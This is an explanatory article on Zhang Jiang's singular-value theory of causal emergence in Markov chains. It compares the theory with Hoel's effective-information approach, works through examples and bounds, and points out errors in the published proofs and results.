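# Zhang Jiang's theory of causal emergence from dynamical reversibility

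## Effective information and the problem of choosing a coarse-graining

Zhang Jiang's theory of causal emergence is a mathematical method for deciding whether a system has stronger cause-and-effect relations under a coarse description than under a fully detailed one. Zhang studies complex systems at Beijing Normal University and at Swarma Research, a Beijing research group. He set out the theory with Tao Ruyi, Leong Keng Hou, Yang Mingzhe and Yuan Bing in a preprint of 23 February 2024, which they revised five times, the last time on 11 March 2025. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) published the article in the journal npj Complexity as *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD*. SVD stands for singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix.

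The idea of causal emergence is older. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, then at the University of Wisconsin, gave it a numerical form in 2013. They measured the strength of a system's causal relations with a quantity called effective information (EI), and found small systems in which EI goes up when one groups the detailed states into fewer, coarser ones. They called the rise causal emergence. Hoel (2017), in *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*, then tied the effect to Claude Shannon's theory of communication. (Hoel has since built a different theory, in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025).)

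Finding the rise in effective information requires choosing how to group the system's states. Zhang's group regards this requirement as a key difficulty of the older theory and proposes calculating the degree of emergence from the singular values of the system's transition probability matrix, without choosing a grouping beforehand. The newer theory is still assessed against the older one, so this section explains the older one first.

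### Markov chains and EI

Both theories treat a system as a Markov chain, whose next state depends only on its present state, with fixed probabilities. For a system with $N$ states, an $N$-by-$N$ table $P$, called the transition matrix (TPM in the papers), fully describes the dynamics. Row $i$, written $P_i$, lists the probabilities of each next state when the system is in state $i$, so every row adds up to 1.

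Now suppose an experimenter sets the system to each of its $N$ states equally often and records what comes next. EI is the information, in bits, that the starting state gives about the next state in this experiment:

$$EI(P)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{KL}\left(P_i\,\|\,\bar P\right),\qquad \bar P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}P_i .$$

Here $\bar P$ is the average of all the rows, and $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_j p_j\log_2(p_j/q_j)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $p$ puts more probability where $q$ has little. A row equal to the average row adds nothing to EI, because starting in that state gives the same distribution over next states as starting in a state chosen uniformly at random.

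Hoel usually illustrates EI with a light switch. If "up" always turns the bulb on and "down" always turns it off, EI is 1 bit. If the bulb fails to light one time in five when the switch is up, EI drops to 0.61 bits.

EI can be low for two quite different reasons, and rearranging the formula separates them, as in *Emergence as the conversion of information*:

$$EI=\Big(\log_2 N-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} H(P_i)\Big)-\Big(\log_2 N-H(\bar P)\Big),$$

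where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty of a distribution in bits. The expression in the first bracket is determinism: how surely a state fixes its successor. The expression in the second is degeneracy: how far different states share successors. Noise lowers determinism. Convergence, where many states lead to the same place, raises degeneracy. EI reaches its ceiling of $\log_2 N$ only when $P$ is a permutation matrix, meaning that each state goes with certainty to a different next state.

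The maximum EI rises with the number of states, $N$. A dial with 256 positions, each giving its own brightness, has an EI of 8 bits, although it is no more reliable than the two-position switch. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides EI by $\log_2 N$ to compare systems of different sizes. The result, here called efficiency (Hoel's word is effectiveness), ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 for both the switch and the dial.

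### A four-state example

Hoel's 2017 paper and the preprint by Zhang's group both use this chain:

$$P=\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&0\\0&0&0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Three states move at random among themselves, with probability 1/3 for each move, and the fourth stays where it is. The average row is $(1/4,1/4,1/4,1/4)$. Each of the first three rows diverges from it by $\log_2(4/3)\approx0.415$ bits, and the last row by $\log_2 4=2$ bits. So

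$$EI=\frac{3\times0.415+2}{4}\approx0.81\text{ bits},$$

and the efficiency is $0.81/2\approx0.41$. Because the average row is uniform, degeneracy is zero. All the loss comes from noise.

Next, merge the three restless states into one macro-state A and call the fourth state B. Hoel's rule for the coarse chain is to average over the members of a group, giving each the same weight, and to add up their probabilities of landing in each group:

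$$P'_{AB}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\sum_{j\in B}P_{ij}.$$

The chain never moves between A and B, so the coarse matrix is the 2-by-2 identity matrix, with an EI of 1 bit and an efficiency of 1. Causal emergence is the difference in EI between the coarse chain and the original, about 0.19 bits. EI rises because removing the noise increases it by more than having fewer states reduces it.

Coarse-graining can also raise EI without noise. Hoel gives a deterministic version of the chain in which the first three states all go to state 1. Determinism is perfect, but degeneracy removes 1.19 of the 2 bits, so EI is again 0.81 bits. The same merger again raises it to 1 bit.

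The gain can be larger if one state stays fixed and the other $N-1$ mix evenly among themselves. With eight states, the EI of the detailed description is 0.54 bits (Hoel reports 0.55). It falls towards zero as $N$ grows, while the EI of the two-state description stays at 1 bit.

### A uniform distribution at every scale

The merged chain's gain of 0.19 bits in this calculation comes entirely from a change of weights, as critics quickly noticed. When the four detailed states are equally likely, A has a probability of 3/4 and B of 1/4, but the coarse EI gives each a weight of 1/2. If the weights stay at 3/4 and 1/4, the merged chain carries 0.81 bits, the same as the detailed one. If the fourth state instead has a weight of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6, the detailed chain carries 1 bit, the same as the merged one with equal weights.

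The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this objection in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* (2017), using an eight-state chain, and called the gain "a normalization issue". He demands that the distribution over macro-states follow from the distribution over micro-states. Under that rule, a coarse description can never be more informative than the full one, since anyone who knows the micro-state can work out the macro-state.

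Hoel accepts that the weights change, and he builds a theory on this in his 2017 paper. Shannon defined the capacity of a communication channel as the most information it can carry under the best choice of inputs. Hoel treats the transition matrix as a channel and grouping as a way of changing the input distribution. The four-state chain has a capacity of 1 bit, which the merger reaches. If the rows of a transition matrix are rearrangements of one another and its columns have equal sums, uniform inputs are already the best, so the chain leaves no room for emergence.

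Hoel defends using a new uniform distribution at each scale. He models this on the randomized trial, in which an experimenter assigns treatments evenly so that the result reflects what the treatments do rather than how often people take them. Similarly, how often someone flips a light switch doesn't affect whether the switch controls the bulb. In *a primer on causal emergence*, a reply to Aaronson, Hoel adds that weights inherited from the microscopic scale would make the strength of the link between switch and bulb depend on how many microscopic arrangements count as "up".

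In the examples above, the two-state chain with inherited weights scores 0.81 bits when A has three members, 0.54 when it has seven and about 0.01 when it has 999, even though its transition matrix is the identity every time. That is a strange way to score a deterministic relation. Aaronson's arithmetic is still right, and "the macro beats the micro" does not mean that a coarse description predicts better than complete knowledge.

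Hoel concedes in the same reply that nobody has proved EI to be the one correct measure of causal strength. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, tested more than a dozen measures on a small model system. All of them showed causal emergence when transitions were uncertain enough, with EI the most conservative, and the result held up fairly well under different distributions of interventions. The effect is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one formula, but the study does less to settle which intervention distributions make a comparison between scales fair.

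In *Causal Emergence*, a critique of Hoel's 2017 paper, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) also object that the uniform distribution comes from outside the system under study. One of their referees, whose report the journal printed with the article, agreed that the choice is arbitrary. But the referee thought uniform weights suit questions about what a mechanism would do under any setting, though not questions about what a system actually does over time.

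For that other question, the referee recommended two theories with which Zhang's group also compares its own. *Reconciling emergences* (Rosas et al., 2020) decomposes the information a system gives about its future and looks for macroscopic features that predict something the parts do not predict separately. *Dynamical independence* (Barnett and Seth, 2023) looks for macroscopic variables that behave as dynamical systems in their own right, with laws distinct from those of the underlying process.

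### Finding the right groups

Suppose one grants Hoel a uniform distribution at each scale. The amount of emergence still depends on who merges what. Here is the four-state chain under three groupings:

| Grouping | EI (bits) | Efficiency | Change in EI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 kept apart | 0.81 | 0.41 | – |
| {1, 2}, {3}, {4} | 0.92 | 0.58 | +0.11 |
| {1, 2, 3}, {4} | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.19 |
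| {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.73 |

Hoel searches all the possible groupings of states and takes the one with the highest EI. This is easy with four states, which can be grouped in only fifteen ways. Eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and sixteen in more than ten billion. A system of just four on-off elements has sixteen states. A network from the 2013 work, which Hoel describes again in the 2016 preprint of the later paper, has six logic gates and therefore 64 states. Its EI rises from 2.43 to 3 bits at the best macroscale. There are more than $10^{60}$ ways to group 64 states, so a search has to be limited to some family of groupings, such as those that merge whole gates.

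Hoel also counts descriptions that leave states out as macroscales, which widens the search further. In one eight-state chain, six states are equally likely to lead to any of the eight, and each of the other two leads only to itself. EI is 0.63 bits for the whole chain and 1 bit for the two steady states alone. In *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026), Hoel calls the set of possible scales "extremely large, even for small systems". According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), one attraction of Zhang's approach is that the singular values can guide the choice of groups in place of an exhaustive search.

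The other difficulty, which a faster computer wouldn't remove, is that the grouping with the highest EI may put together states that behave differently. This is sometimes harmless. Hoel gives an eight-state chain in which seven states all have different transition probabilities, but merging them raises EI from 0.81 to 1 bit. Each of the seven moves only to states within the group, so their differences don't affect the coarse-grained dynamics. The chain is lumpable under this grouping, which means that all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving into each group.

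But choosing the grouping with the highest EI does not guarantee lumpability. Suppose one row of the four-state chain is changed so that state 3 moves to state 4 with probability 1/10 and otherwise moves evenly among the first three states. The detailed EI is then 0.73 bits. Of the fifteen groupings, A = {1, 2, 3} and B = {4} still has the highest EI, at 0.89 bits. In the merged chain, A moves to B with probability 1/30, but no member of A has that probability. States 1 and 2 never move to B, and state 3 does so three times as often as A does in the merged chain. The intervention "set the system to A" therefore has no definite result, because the result depends on which member of A the experimenter uses.

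Eberhardt and Lee press this point against Hoel's theory. The averaging rule gives a single number for A only by stipulating that an intervention on A is spread evenly over its members. One of their examples is HDL and LDL, two forms of cholesterol whose effects can counteract each other. The referee replied that lumping such opposites together should weaken the measured causal power, so a search for the highest EI would avoid it. This reply is fair for strong opposites, but the altered chain suggests that it fails for milder differences, where removing noise raises EI more than blurring the distinction lowers it.

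Eberhardt and Lee also criticize Hoel's definition by showing that coarse-graining a chain and then running it for two steps can give a different result from running the detailed chain for two steps and then coarse-graining. The averaging rule assumes that the members of a group are equally likely, but after one step of the detailed dynamics they usually aren't. The coarse chain still treats them as equally likely at the next step. The altered chain above happens to avoid this problem because any probability that stays in A spreads evenly over its members again. In general, a coarse matrix with a high EI may describe one step well on average but diverge from the original system over later steps.

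## Dynamical reversibility and its measure by singular values

Zhang's group starts from a property of the detailed transition matrix that can be checked without grouping states. *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* defines a Markov chain as dynamically reversible if its transition matrix $P$ has an inverse that is also a transition matrix. The inverse undoes a step of the chain, and because it is a transition matrix, the reverse process is also a Markov chain.

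The second condition is much harder to meet. Take a two-state chain that stays where it is with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Its inverse is

$$P^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1.125&-0.125\\-0.125&1.125\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix correctly recovers yesterday's distribution from today's, but no chain can have a transition probability of −0.125.

Only permutation matrices meet both conditions. Suppose that state $i$ could move to either $j$ or $k$, and let $Q$ be the inverse of $P$. A step of $P$ from $i$ followed by a step of $Q$ must return to $i$ with certainty, so $Q$ must send both $j$ and $k$ to $i$. But then $Q$ has two identical rows and cannot be invertible, which is a contradiction. So every state has exactly one successor. No two states can share a successor, because $P$ would then have two identical rows and no inverse.

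The journal's *Supplementary Information for Dynamics Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence* proves the same proposition with eigenvalues. The proof assumes that every invertible matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors. This is false in general, but the proposition is still correct.

### Time reversibility is a different property

Dynamical reversibility means that someone who knows the present state of a Markov chain can name the previous one. Probability theorists usually call a chain reversible in a different sense. They mean that it is time reversible, which requires detailed balance, $\mu_i p_{ij}=\mu_j p_{ji}$, where $\mu_i$ is the long-run share of time that the chain spends in state $i$. As much probability then flows from $i$ to $j$ as from $j$ to $i$, so someone watching a film of the chain couldn't tell whether the film was running backwards.

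Zhang's group claims that dynamical reversibility implies time reversibility (Lemma 3 in the supplement). A three-state cycle is a counterexample. If 1 always goes to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, the transition matrix is a permutation matrix and the past is fully recoverable. The chain spends a third of its time in each state, so the flow from 1 to 2 is 1/3, while the flow from 2 to 1 is zero. Time reversibility requires these two flows to be equal.

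The error is in the line of the proof that sets $P=P^{-1}=P^T$, where $P^T$ is $P$ with its rows and columns exchanged. Every permutation matrix satisfies $P^{-1}=P^T$, but $P=P^{-1}$ holds only if the permutation consists of swaps and fixed points, as four of the six permutations of three states do. Both the lemma and this line remain in the published supplement. The converse fails too, since a chain whose state is set by a fair coin toss at every step satisfies detailed balance, but its matrix has no inverse.

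None of the results about singular values depends on the lemma. The supplement calls permutation matrices symmetric once more, in the proof that they maximize the new measure, but that proof requires only $PP^T=I$, which holds for every permutation matrix.

### Singular values

Permutation matrices are rare, so the theory uses singular values to measure how close an arbitrary $P$ is to being one.

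A matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and each list can be pictured as an arrow. In two dimensions, the tips of all arrows of length 1 form a circle, which the matrix maps onto an ellipse. The singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's two axes. An $N$-by-$N$ matrix has $N$ singular values, by convention listed in descending order, $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_N\ge0$. A singular value of zero means the matrix flattens one direction completely. The number of non-zero singular values is the rank, which is also the number of linearly independent rows, meaning the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others.

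The singular values of $P$ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $PP^T$, whose entries are the dot products of the rows of $P$ with each other and with themselves. In the four-state chain of the previous section, the dot products among the three identical rows are all 1/3, including each row with itself. The last row gives 1 with itself and 0 with the others. The eigenvalues are therefore 1, 1, 0 and 0, the singular values are the same, and the rank is 2. For a permutation matrix, $PP^T$ is the identity, so every singular value is 1.

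### From rank to Γ

Zhang's group builds its measure from two familiar quantities, each of which detects one of the two ways in which a chain can fail to be reversible. The rank falls when states share successors. The sum of the squared entries of $P$, which equals $\sum_i\sigma_i^2$, falls when transitions are noisy, and it reaches its maximum of $N$ only when every row is "one-hot", with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Three two-state chains show what each quantity misses:

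| Chain | Rows | Rank | Sum of squares | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stays put | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Almost a coin toss | (0.51, 0.49), (0.49, 0.51) | 2 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Always goes to state 1 | (1, 0), (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

The chain that stays in its current state has the same rank as the near coin toss and the same sum of squared singular values as the chain whose previous state can't be recovered, so neither measure alone distinguishes it from both.

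Since the rank is $\sum_i\sigma_i^0$ (counting only non-zero values), both quantities belong to one family:

$$\Gamma_\alpha=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i^{\alpha},\qquad 0<\alpha<2.$$

An exponent near 0 makes the measure mostly sensitive to degeneracy, and an exponent near 2 makes it mostly sensitive to determinism. The definition excludes 0 and 2 themselves because matrices other than permutations also reach the maximum at those values. At 0 the measure also equals the rank, which jumps when a tiny change in $P$ turns a zero singular value into a non-zero one. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SVD-based Causal Emergence for Gaussian Iterative Systems*, found the same pattern in continuous systems with Gaussian noise. At $\alpha=2$ their version of the measure depends only on the noise in predicting forwards, and near 0 it depends only on the noise in inferring backwards.

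Both papers take $\alpha=1$ as a compromise. The measure is then the sum of the singular values, written Γ and called the nuclear norm. This choice of $\alpha$ is a convention, and neither paper gives an argument that 1 is the right balance.

Γ is at most $N$. The squared entries in any row of $P$ add up to at most 1, so $\sum\sigma_i^2\le N$, and $N$ non-negative numbers whose squares add up to at most $N$ have a sum of at most $N$. The sum is $N$ only if each $\sigma_i$ equals 1, which makes $P$ a permutation matrix.

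Γ is also at least 1. Because every row of $P$ adds up to 1, $P$ leaves the arrow $(1,1,\dots,1)$ unchanged. The largest stretch $\sigma_1$ therefore can't be below 1, as Hoel also notes in *Causal Emergence 2.0*. Γ equals 1 only when every entry of $P$ is $1/N$. (The supplement argues for this minimum by reducing the number of non-zero singular values, but a matrix with fewer of them can have a larger sum. The bound on $\sigma_1$ closes the gap.)

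Γ can be larger in larger systems, so Zhang's group divides it by the number of states, N, to get $\gamma=\Gamma/N$. If we think of the chain as a communication channel and each row as a pathway through it, γ is the average reversibility per pathway. It equals 1 for permutation matrices of any size.

### Four worked matrices

Zhang's group illustrates the measure with four matrices. The first is close to a permutation. States 1 and 4 never change. State 2 moves to state 3 with probability 0.9 and to state 4 with probability 0.1. State 3 moves to state 2 with probability 0.9 and stays where it is with probability 0.1.

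The second matrix is noisier. State 1 moves to states 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. State 2 moves to state 3 with probability 0.6, and stays put or moves to state 1 with probability 0.2 each. State 3 moves to state 2 with probability 0.9 and to state 4 with probability 0.1. State 4 moves to state 1 with probability 0.91 and to state 3 with probability 0.09.

The other two matrices are the four-state chain from the previous section and its two-state merger.

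| Matrix | EI (bits) | Efficiency | Γ | γ | log₂ Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-permutation | 1.76 | 0.88 | 3.81 | 0.95 | 1.93 |
| Noisy | 0.77 | 0.39 | 2.66 | 0.66 | 1.41 |
| Four-state chain | 0.81 | 0.41 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two-state merger | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The group infers from these examples that γ and efficiency are correlated. They are, but the noisy matrix has slightly less EI than the four-state chain despite having considerably more Γ. The noisy matrix's four rows are linearly independent, so it has four non-zero singular values, while the four-state chain has only two.

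### Why reversibility might track causal strength

The case for using Γ in a theory of causation rests on Comolatti and Hoel's finding, in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, that measures of causation from many fields combine sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause, and necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect when the cause is absent. In the four-state chain, the move from state 1 to state 2 has a sufficiency of 1/3. If the chain starts in one of the other three states at random, it reaches state 2 with probability 2/9, so the necessity is 7/9.

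When both ingredients are 1 for every transition that occurs, causes and effects correspond one to one, so the transition matrix is a permutation matrix. Zhang's group concludes that a chain gains causal strength as it approaches reversibility, and that causal emergence amounts to the emergence of reversibility.

This argument shows only that permutation matrices maximize both measures. Many functions peak at permutation matrices but are poor measures of causal strength elsewhere. For example, the absolute value of the determinant reaches its maximum of 1 only at permutation matrices, but it is 0 both for pure noise and for the four-state chain, which has 0.81 bits of EI. Theorems and simulations are needed to determine whether Γ follows causal strength between the extremes.

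### The proved bounds

Both EI and $\log_2\Gamma$ range from 0 to $\log_2N$. They reach the top at the same matrices, and both are zero when every entry is $1/N$. Between these ends, the main theorem of Zhang's group gives, for $\alpha=1$,

$$\log_2\Gamma-\log_2N\;\le\;EI\;\le\;2\log_2\Gamma .$$

The lower bound on EI is trivial. Its left-hand side is never positive, because Γ never exceeds $N$, and EI is never negative. The supplement derives the bound from these two facts.

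The upper bound on EI comes from bounding its two terms. The entropy of the average row is at most $\log_2N$. By the concavity of the logarithm, the average negative entropy of the rows is at most $\log_2\sum_{ij}p_{ij}^2-\log_2N$. Adding the two shows that EI is at most $\log_2\sum_{ij}p_{ij}^2$, which is at most $\log_2\Gamma^2$. But EI can't exceed $\log_2N$ anyway, so the bound only helps when Γ is below $\sqrt N$. None of the four matrices in the table has a Γ that small.

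### Simulations

With so little proved, the claim that EI behaves roughly like $\log\Gamma$ rests mainly on simulations. Zhang's group generated matrices in three ways:

- They took random permutation matrices and "softened" them, replacing the single 1 in each row with a bell curve centred on the same place. A wider curve means more noise.
- They did the same to 50-state identity matrices after replacing a chosen number of rows with copies of one row, which adds degeneracy.
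- They drew every entry at random between 0 and 1 and rescaled the rows, making 100 matrices of each size from 2 to 100 states.

EI and Γ rose together in all three sets. For softened permutations, the association held for other choices of α, although the curves changed shape. Hoel ran a similar comparison in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, starting with eight states that each transition to themselves, then adding noise, shared successors or both. γ fell along with the causal measures, but at full randomness, where Γ is 1, γ is 1/8 rather than zero.

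The softened matrices favour the approximation, since softening moves a matrix steadily from one extreme that the two measures share towards the other. The random matrices support it less well than the reported correlation suggests. For large $N$, a standard estimate from random matrix theory puts Γ near $1+0.49\sqrt N$ for matrices drawn this way, while EI stays near 0.28 bits. At 100 states, $\log_2\Gamma$ is about 2.6 bits, more than nine times EI, and the gap widens as $N$ grows. The two measures may still correlate well among matrices of the same size, but $\log\Gamma$ can't replace EI for comparisons across sizes.

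### A tighter upper bound

In every simulation, EI stayed below $\log_2\Gamma$, which is half the proved upper bound. Zhang's group conjectured that this always holds, but left the proof to future work and listed the lack of one among the paper's limitations. In 2025, Liu, Pan and colleagues still described the discrete theory as lacking an exact relation to EI.

The conjecture is true, and a short direct calculation proves it. (The calculation comes from neither paper.) Let $c_j$ be the sum of column $j$ of $P$, leaving out any columns of zeros. Splitting the logarithm in the definition of EI gives

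$$EI=\sum_{i,j}\frac{p_{ij}}{N}\log_2\frac{N p_{ij}}{\sqrt{c_j}}-\frac12\sum_j\frac{c_j}{N}\log_2c_j .$$

The last sum is the degeneracy from the previous section, here called $D$, and it is never negative. The weights $p_{ij}/N$ add up to 1, so by the concavity of the logarithm the first sum is at most $\log_2S$, where

$$S=\sum_{i,j}\frac{p_{ij}^2}{\sqrt{c_j}} .$$

We still need to show that $S\le\Gamma$. Let $W$ be the matrix $P$ with each column $j$ divided by $\sqrt{c_j}$. Each row of $P$ is a probability distribution, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so $|Px|^2\le\sum_jc_jx_j^2$ for any arrow $x$. Replacing each $x_j$ with $x_j/\sqrt{c_j}$ gives $|Wx|^2\le|x|^2$. So $W$ never lengthens an arrow, and its largest singular value is 1.

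Now $S$ is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $W^TP$. Write $P$ as $\sum_k\sigma_ku_kv_k^T$, where the $u_k$ and $v_k$ are arrows of length 1. The trace is then $\sum_k\sigma_k\,(u_k^TWv_k)$. None of the factors in brackets exceeds 1, because $W$ lengthens nothing, so the total is at most $\sum_k\sigma_k=\Gamma$. Altogether,

$$EI+\tfrac12D\;\le\;\log_2\Gamma .$$

This is slightly stronger than the conjecture and shows that the gap between the two measures is at least half the degeneracy. For other exponents $\alpha$ between 0 and 2, dividing by $c_j^{1-\alpha/2}$ instead of $\sqrt{c_j}$ and using Hansen's operator inequality in the last step gives $EI+\frac{\alpha}{2}D\le\log_2\Gamma_\alpha$.

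No comparable bound holds in the other direction, because Γ can be large when EI is zero.

Liu, Pan and colleagues give a closer relation for Gaussian systems, but it doesn't hold as printed. According to their theorem, $\ln\Gamma$ is an exact linear function of EI when the noise in inferring backwards has unit variance in every direction. For a single variable that is multiplied by $A$ at each step and then receives noise of standard deviation $s$, their formulas make Γ proportional to $\sqrt{|A|}/s$, while EI depends only on $|A|/s$. The theorem's condition is then $|A|=s$, and every system that meets it has the same EI, but Γ is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$ at $A=s=2$ than at $A=s=1$. Both quantities do still rise with $|A|$ and fall with noise in these formulas.

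### Where the two measures part

The clearest disagreement concerns chains whose rows are all identical. The present state then gives no information about the next, and EI is zero. Γ is $\sqrt N$ times the length of the common row. If all four states of a chain go to state 1, Γ is 2, the same as for the four-state chain with 0.81 bits of EI. With 100 states it is 10. (In these examples the gap is exactly half the degeneracy, so the constant in the bound above can't be improved.)

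Zhang's group presents this as an advantage because Γ contains information about the rows that EI lacks. It does, but that information is about determinism. A chain that sends every state to the same state erases all information about its past, so a measure of reversibility should rank it lowest, along with pure noise.

For two states one can see the whole picture. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of staying in states 1 and 2,

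$$\Gamma=\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2+q^2+(1-q)^2+2\,|p+q-1|}.$$

The rows are identical whenever $p+q=1$. Along that line, EI is zero, while Γ varies between 1 in the middle and 1.41 at the ends. Both are convex functions of the matrix; for EI, this follows from a textbook property of mutual information with fixed inputs. Zhang's group attributes some of the difference in shape to Γ being convex and EI not. The group infers that EI isn't convex in the supplement from its negative mixed second derivatives, but convex functions can have those.

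The difference between EI and the rank that matters most for the theory is how they treat mixtures of rows. EI depends on how far each row is from the average row, while the rank depends on whether any row is a weighted sum of others, which can happen even when no two rows are alike. For example, three states with rows $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(\frac12,\frac12,0)$ all behave differently, but the third row is the average of the first two, so one singular value is zero. Here EI is 0.67 bits and $\log_2\Gamma$ is 1.15.

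Zhang's group compared $\log\Gamma$ with EI on 50-state matrices built from a few softened one-hot rows and random combinations of them. With few independent rows, the gap between the two measures shrank as the softening increased. With many independent rows and little softening, the matrices were close to permutations and both measures approached their common maximum.

Zhang's position has since become more cautious. The 2024 preprint proposed the approximate relation $EI\sim\log\Gamma$. In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang write that EI and average reversibility "address different questions", and they do not equate the two values.

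## Causal emergence read from the singular values

Dropping a zero from a list of numbers leaves their sum unchanged and raises their average. *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* applies this to the singular values of $P$. If the rank $r$ is below the number of states $N$, some singular values are zero, and the chain has what Zhang's group calls clear causal emergence. Its degree is the average of the non-zero singular values minus the average of all of them:

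$$\Delta\Gamma=\frac{\Gamma}{r}-\frac{\Gamma}{N}.$$

The four-state chain has singular values 1, 1, 0 and 0, so ΔΓ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Merging the three states that move among themselves also raises the average reversibility γ from 0.5 to 1, so here ΔΓ equals the gain in γ from an actual coarse-graining.

Exact zeros rarely survive noise, so the group adds a second case, vague causal emergence. One chooses a threshold ε and keeps only the $r_\epsilon$ singular values above it:

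$$\Delta\Gamma(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{r_\epsilon}\sum_{i=1}^{r_\epsilon}\sigma_i-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i .$$

Setting ε to zero gives back the clear case.

Zhang's group interprets these formulas in terms of redundancy, treating the rows of $P$ as information pathways that partly duplicate one another when they are linearly dependent. The directions with zero or near-zero singular values then carry little or no information, and a good coarse description would discard them. On this reading, ΔΓ is the largest gain in average reversibility that coarse-graining could achieve, and ε is the precision required of the coarse description. Because neither formula includes a grouping of states, the group calls the result an intrinsic and objective property of the dynamics.

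### The threshold

ε is still a choice, and a lot depends on it. Zhang's group looks for a sharp drop in the list of singular values and places ε there. As worded, the definition of vague emergence requires only that some singular value exceed ε, which even a permutation matrix satisfies. The intended condition is presumably the one in *Supplementary Information for Dynamics Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence*, that ΔΓ is positive for some ε.

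Every chain meets that condition unless its transition matrix $P$ is a permutation matrix. If all the singular values are equal, each is at least 1, because $\sigma_1$ is. Their squares add up to at most $N$, so each is exactly 1 and $P$ is a permutation matrix. In any other chain, a threshold between the smallest and the largest singular value makes ΔΓ positive. The degree of vague emergence at a justifiable threshold is therefore what matters, because merely finding it at some threshold is uninformative.

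The choice of ε is sometimes easy to justify. Suppose three states each stay put with probability 1/2 and move to each of the other two with probability 1/4, while a fourth state never changes. The singular values are 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.25. There is no clear emergence, but any ε between 0.25 and 1 gives the same ΔΓ of 0.375, and merging the three states raises EI from 0.875 bits to 1.

Other chains have no such gap. The supplement illustrates vague emergence with a three-state transition matrix from Eberhardt and Lee's *Causal Emergence*, whose rows are (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0, 0, 1). Its singular values are 1.06, 0.80 and 0.35. The supplement sets ε at 0.35 and gets a ΔΓ of 0.19. An ε of 0.8 would give 0.32, and an ε of zero would give no emergence.

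### Tests on networks and an automaton

Zhang's group tried the measure on several systems, including Boolean networks (on-off nodes that update by fixed rules) from Hoel's papers.

| System | States | Singular values kept | ε | ΔΓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-node Boolean network | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same with added noise | 16 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Six-node Boolean network | 64 | 8 | 0 | 2.23 |
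| Network with five communities | 100 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.56 |

For the second row, the group added random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.03 to the entries of the matrix and rescaled the rows. All the zero singular values became positive, but the drop after the fourth singular value remained easy to see and ΔΓ barely changed. The conclusion that emergence occurs in both Boolean networks agrees with Hoel's.

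The last network links two nodes with probability 0.9 if they belong to the same community and 0.1 if they don't. The Markov chain describes a walker that moves to a random neighbour at each step. The singular values drop sharply after the fifth, and the network has five communities.

Agreement with EI is less straightforward here. A node has about 25 neighbours out of 100, so the detailed chain has an EI of about $\log_2(100/25)=2$ bits. Merging each community into one state lowers EI to about 0.8 bits, so by Hoel's original criterion there is no causal emergence. Efficiency does rise, from roughly 0.30 to 0.34, and the group maximized efficiency instead of EI when it compared the two theories on such networks.

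The group also applied ΔΓ to a cellular automaton, a row of on-off cells that each update according to their own state and those of their two neighbours. For given neighbour states, each cell has a 2-by-2 transition matrix. The group used rule 40 and marked every cell and time step with a positive ΔΓ as a local emergent structure. (The rule table in the article is rule 20 in the usual numbering, but the results below hold for both.) ΔΓ is positive, at 0.71, exactly when the neighbours alone determine the cell's next state. The two rows of the cell's matrix are then identical and its EI is zero. It is odd to classify these cells as causally emergent, since their own state has no effect on their next one.

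### Is ΔΓ the largest possible gain?

The six-node network is a counterexample to the claim that ΔΓ is the largest possible gain in average reversibility. Its γ is 0.32, and the coarse-graining that the group finds for it raises γ to 1.0, a gain of 0.68. No chain can have a γ above 1, so no coarse-graining of this network can gain more than 0.68, and the reported ΔΓ of 2.23 cannot be achieved.

The excess comes from shared successors. When every state has a single certain successor, each distinct successor gives one non-zero singular value, equal to the square root of the number of states that share it. The 64 states of this network have eight different successors, shared by 27, 9, 9, 9, 3, 3, 3 and 1 states. These counts reproduce both the reported Γ of 20.39 and Hoel's EI of 2.43 bits. The largest singular value is $\sqrt{27}\approx5.2$, and the average of the eight is 2.55. After merging,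 each macro-state has its own successor, and all eight singular values are 1.

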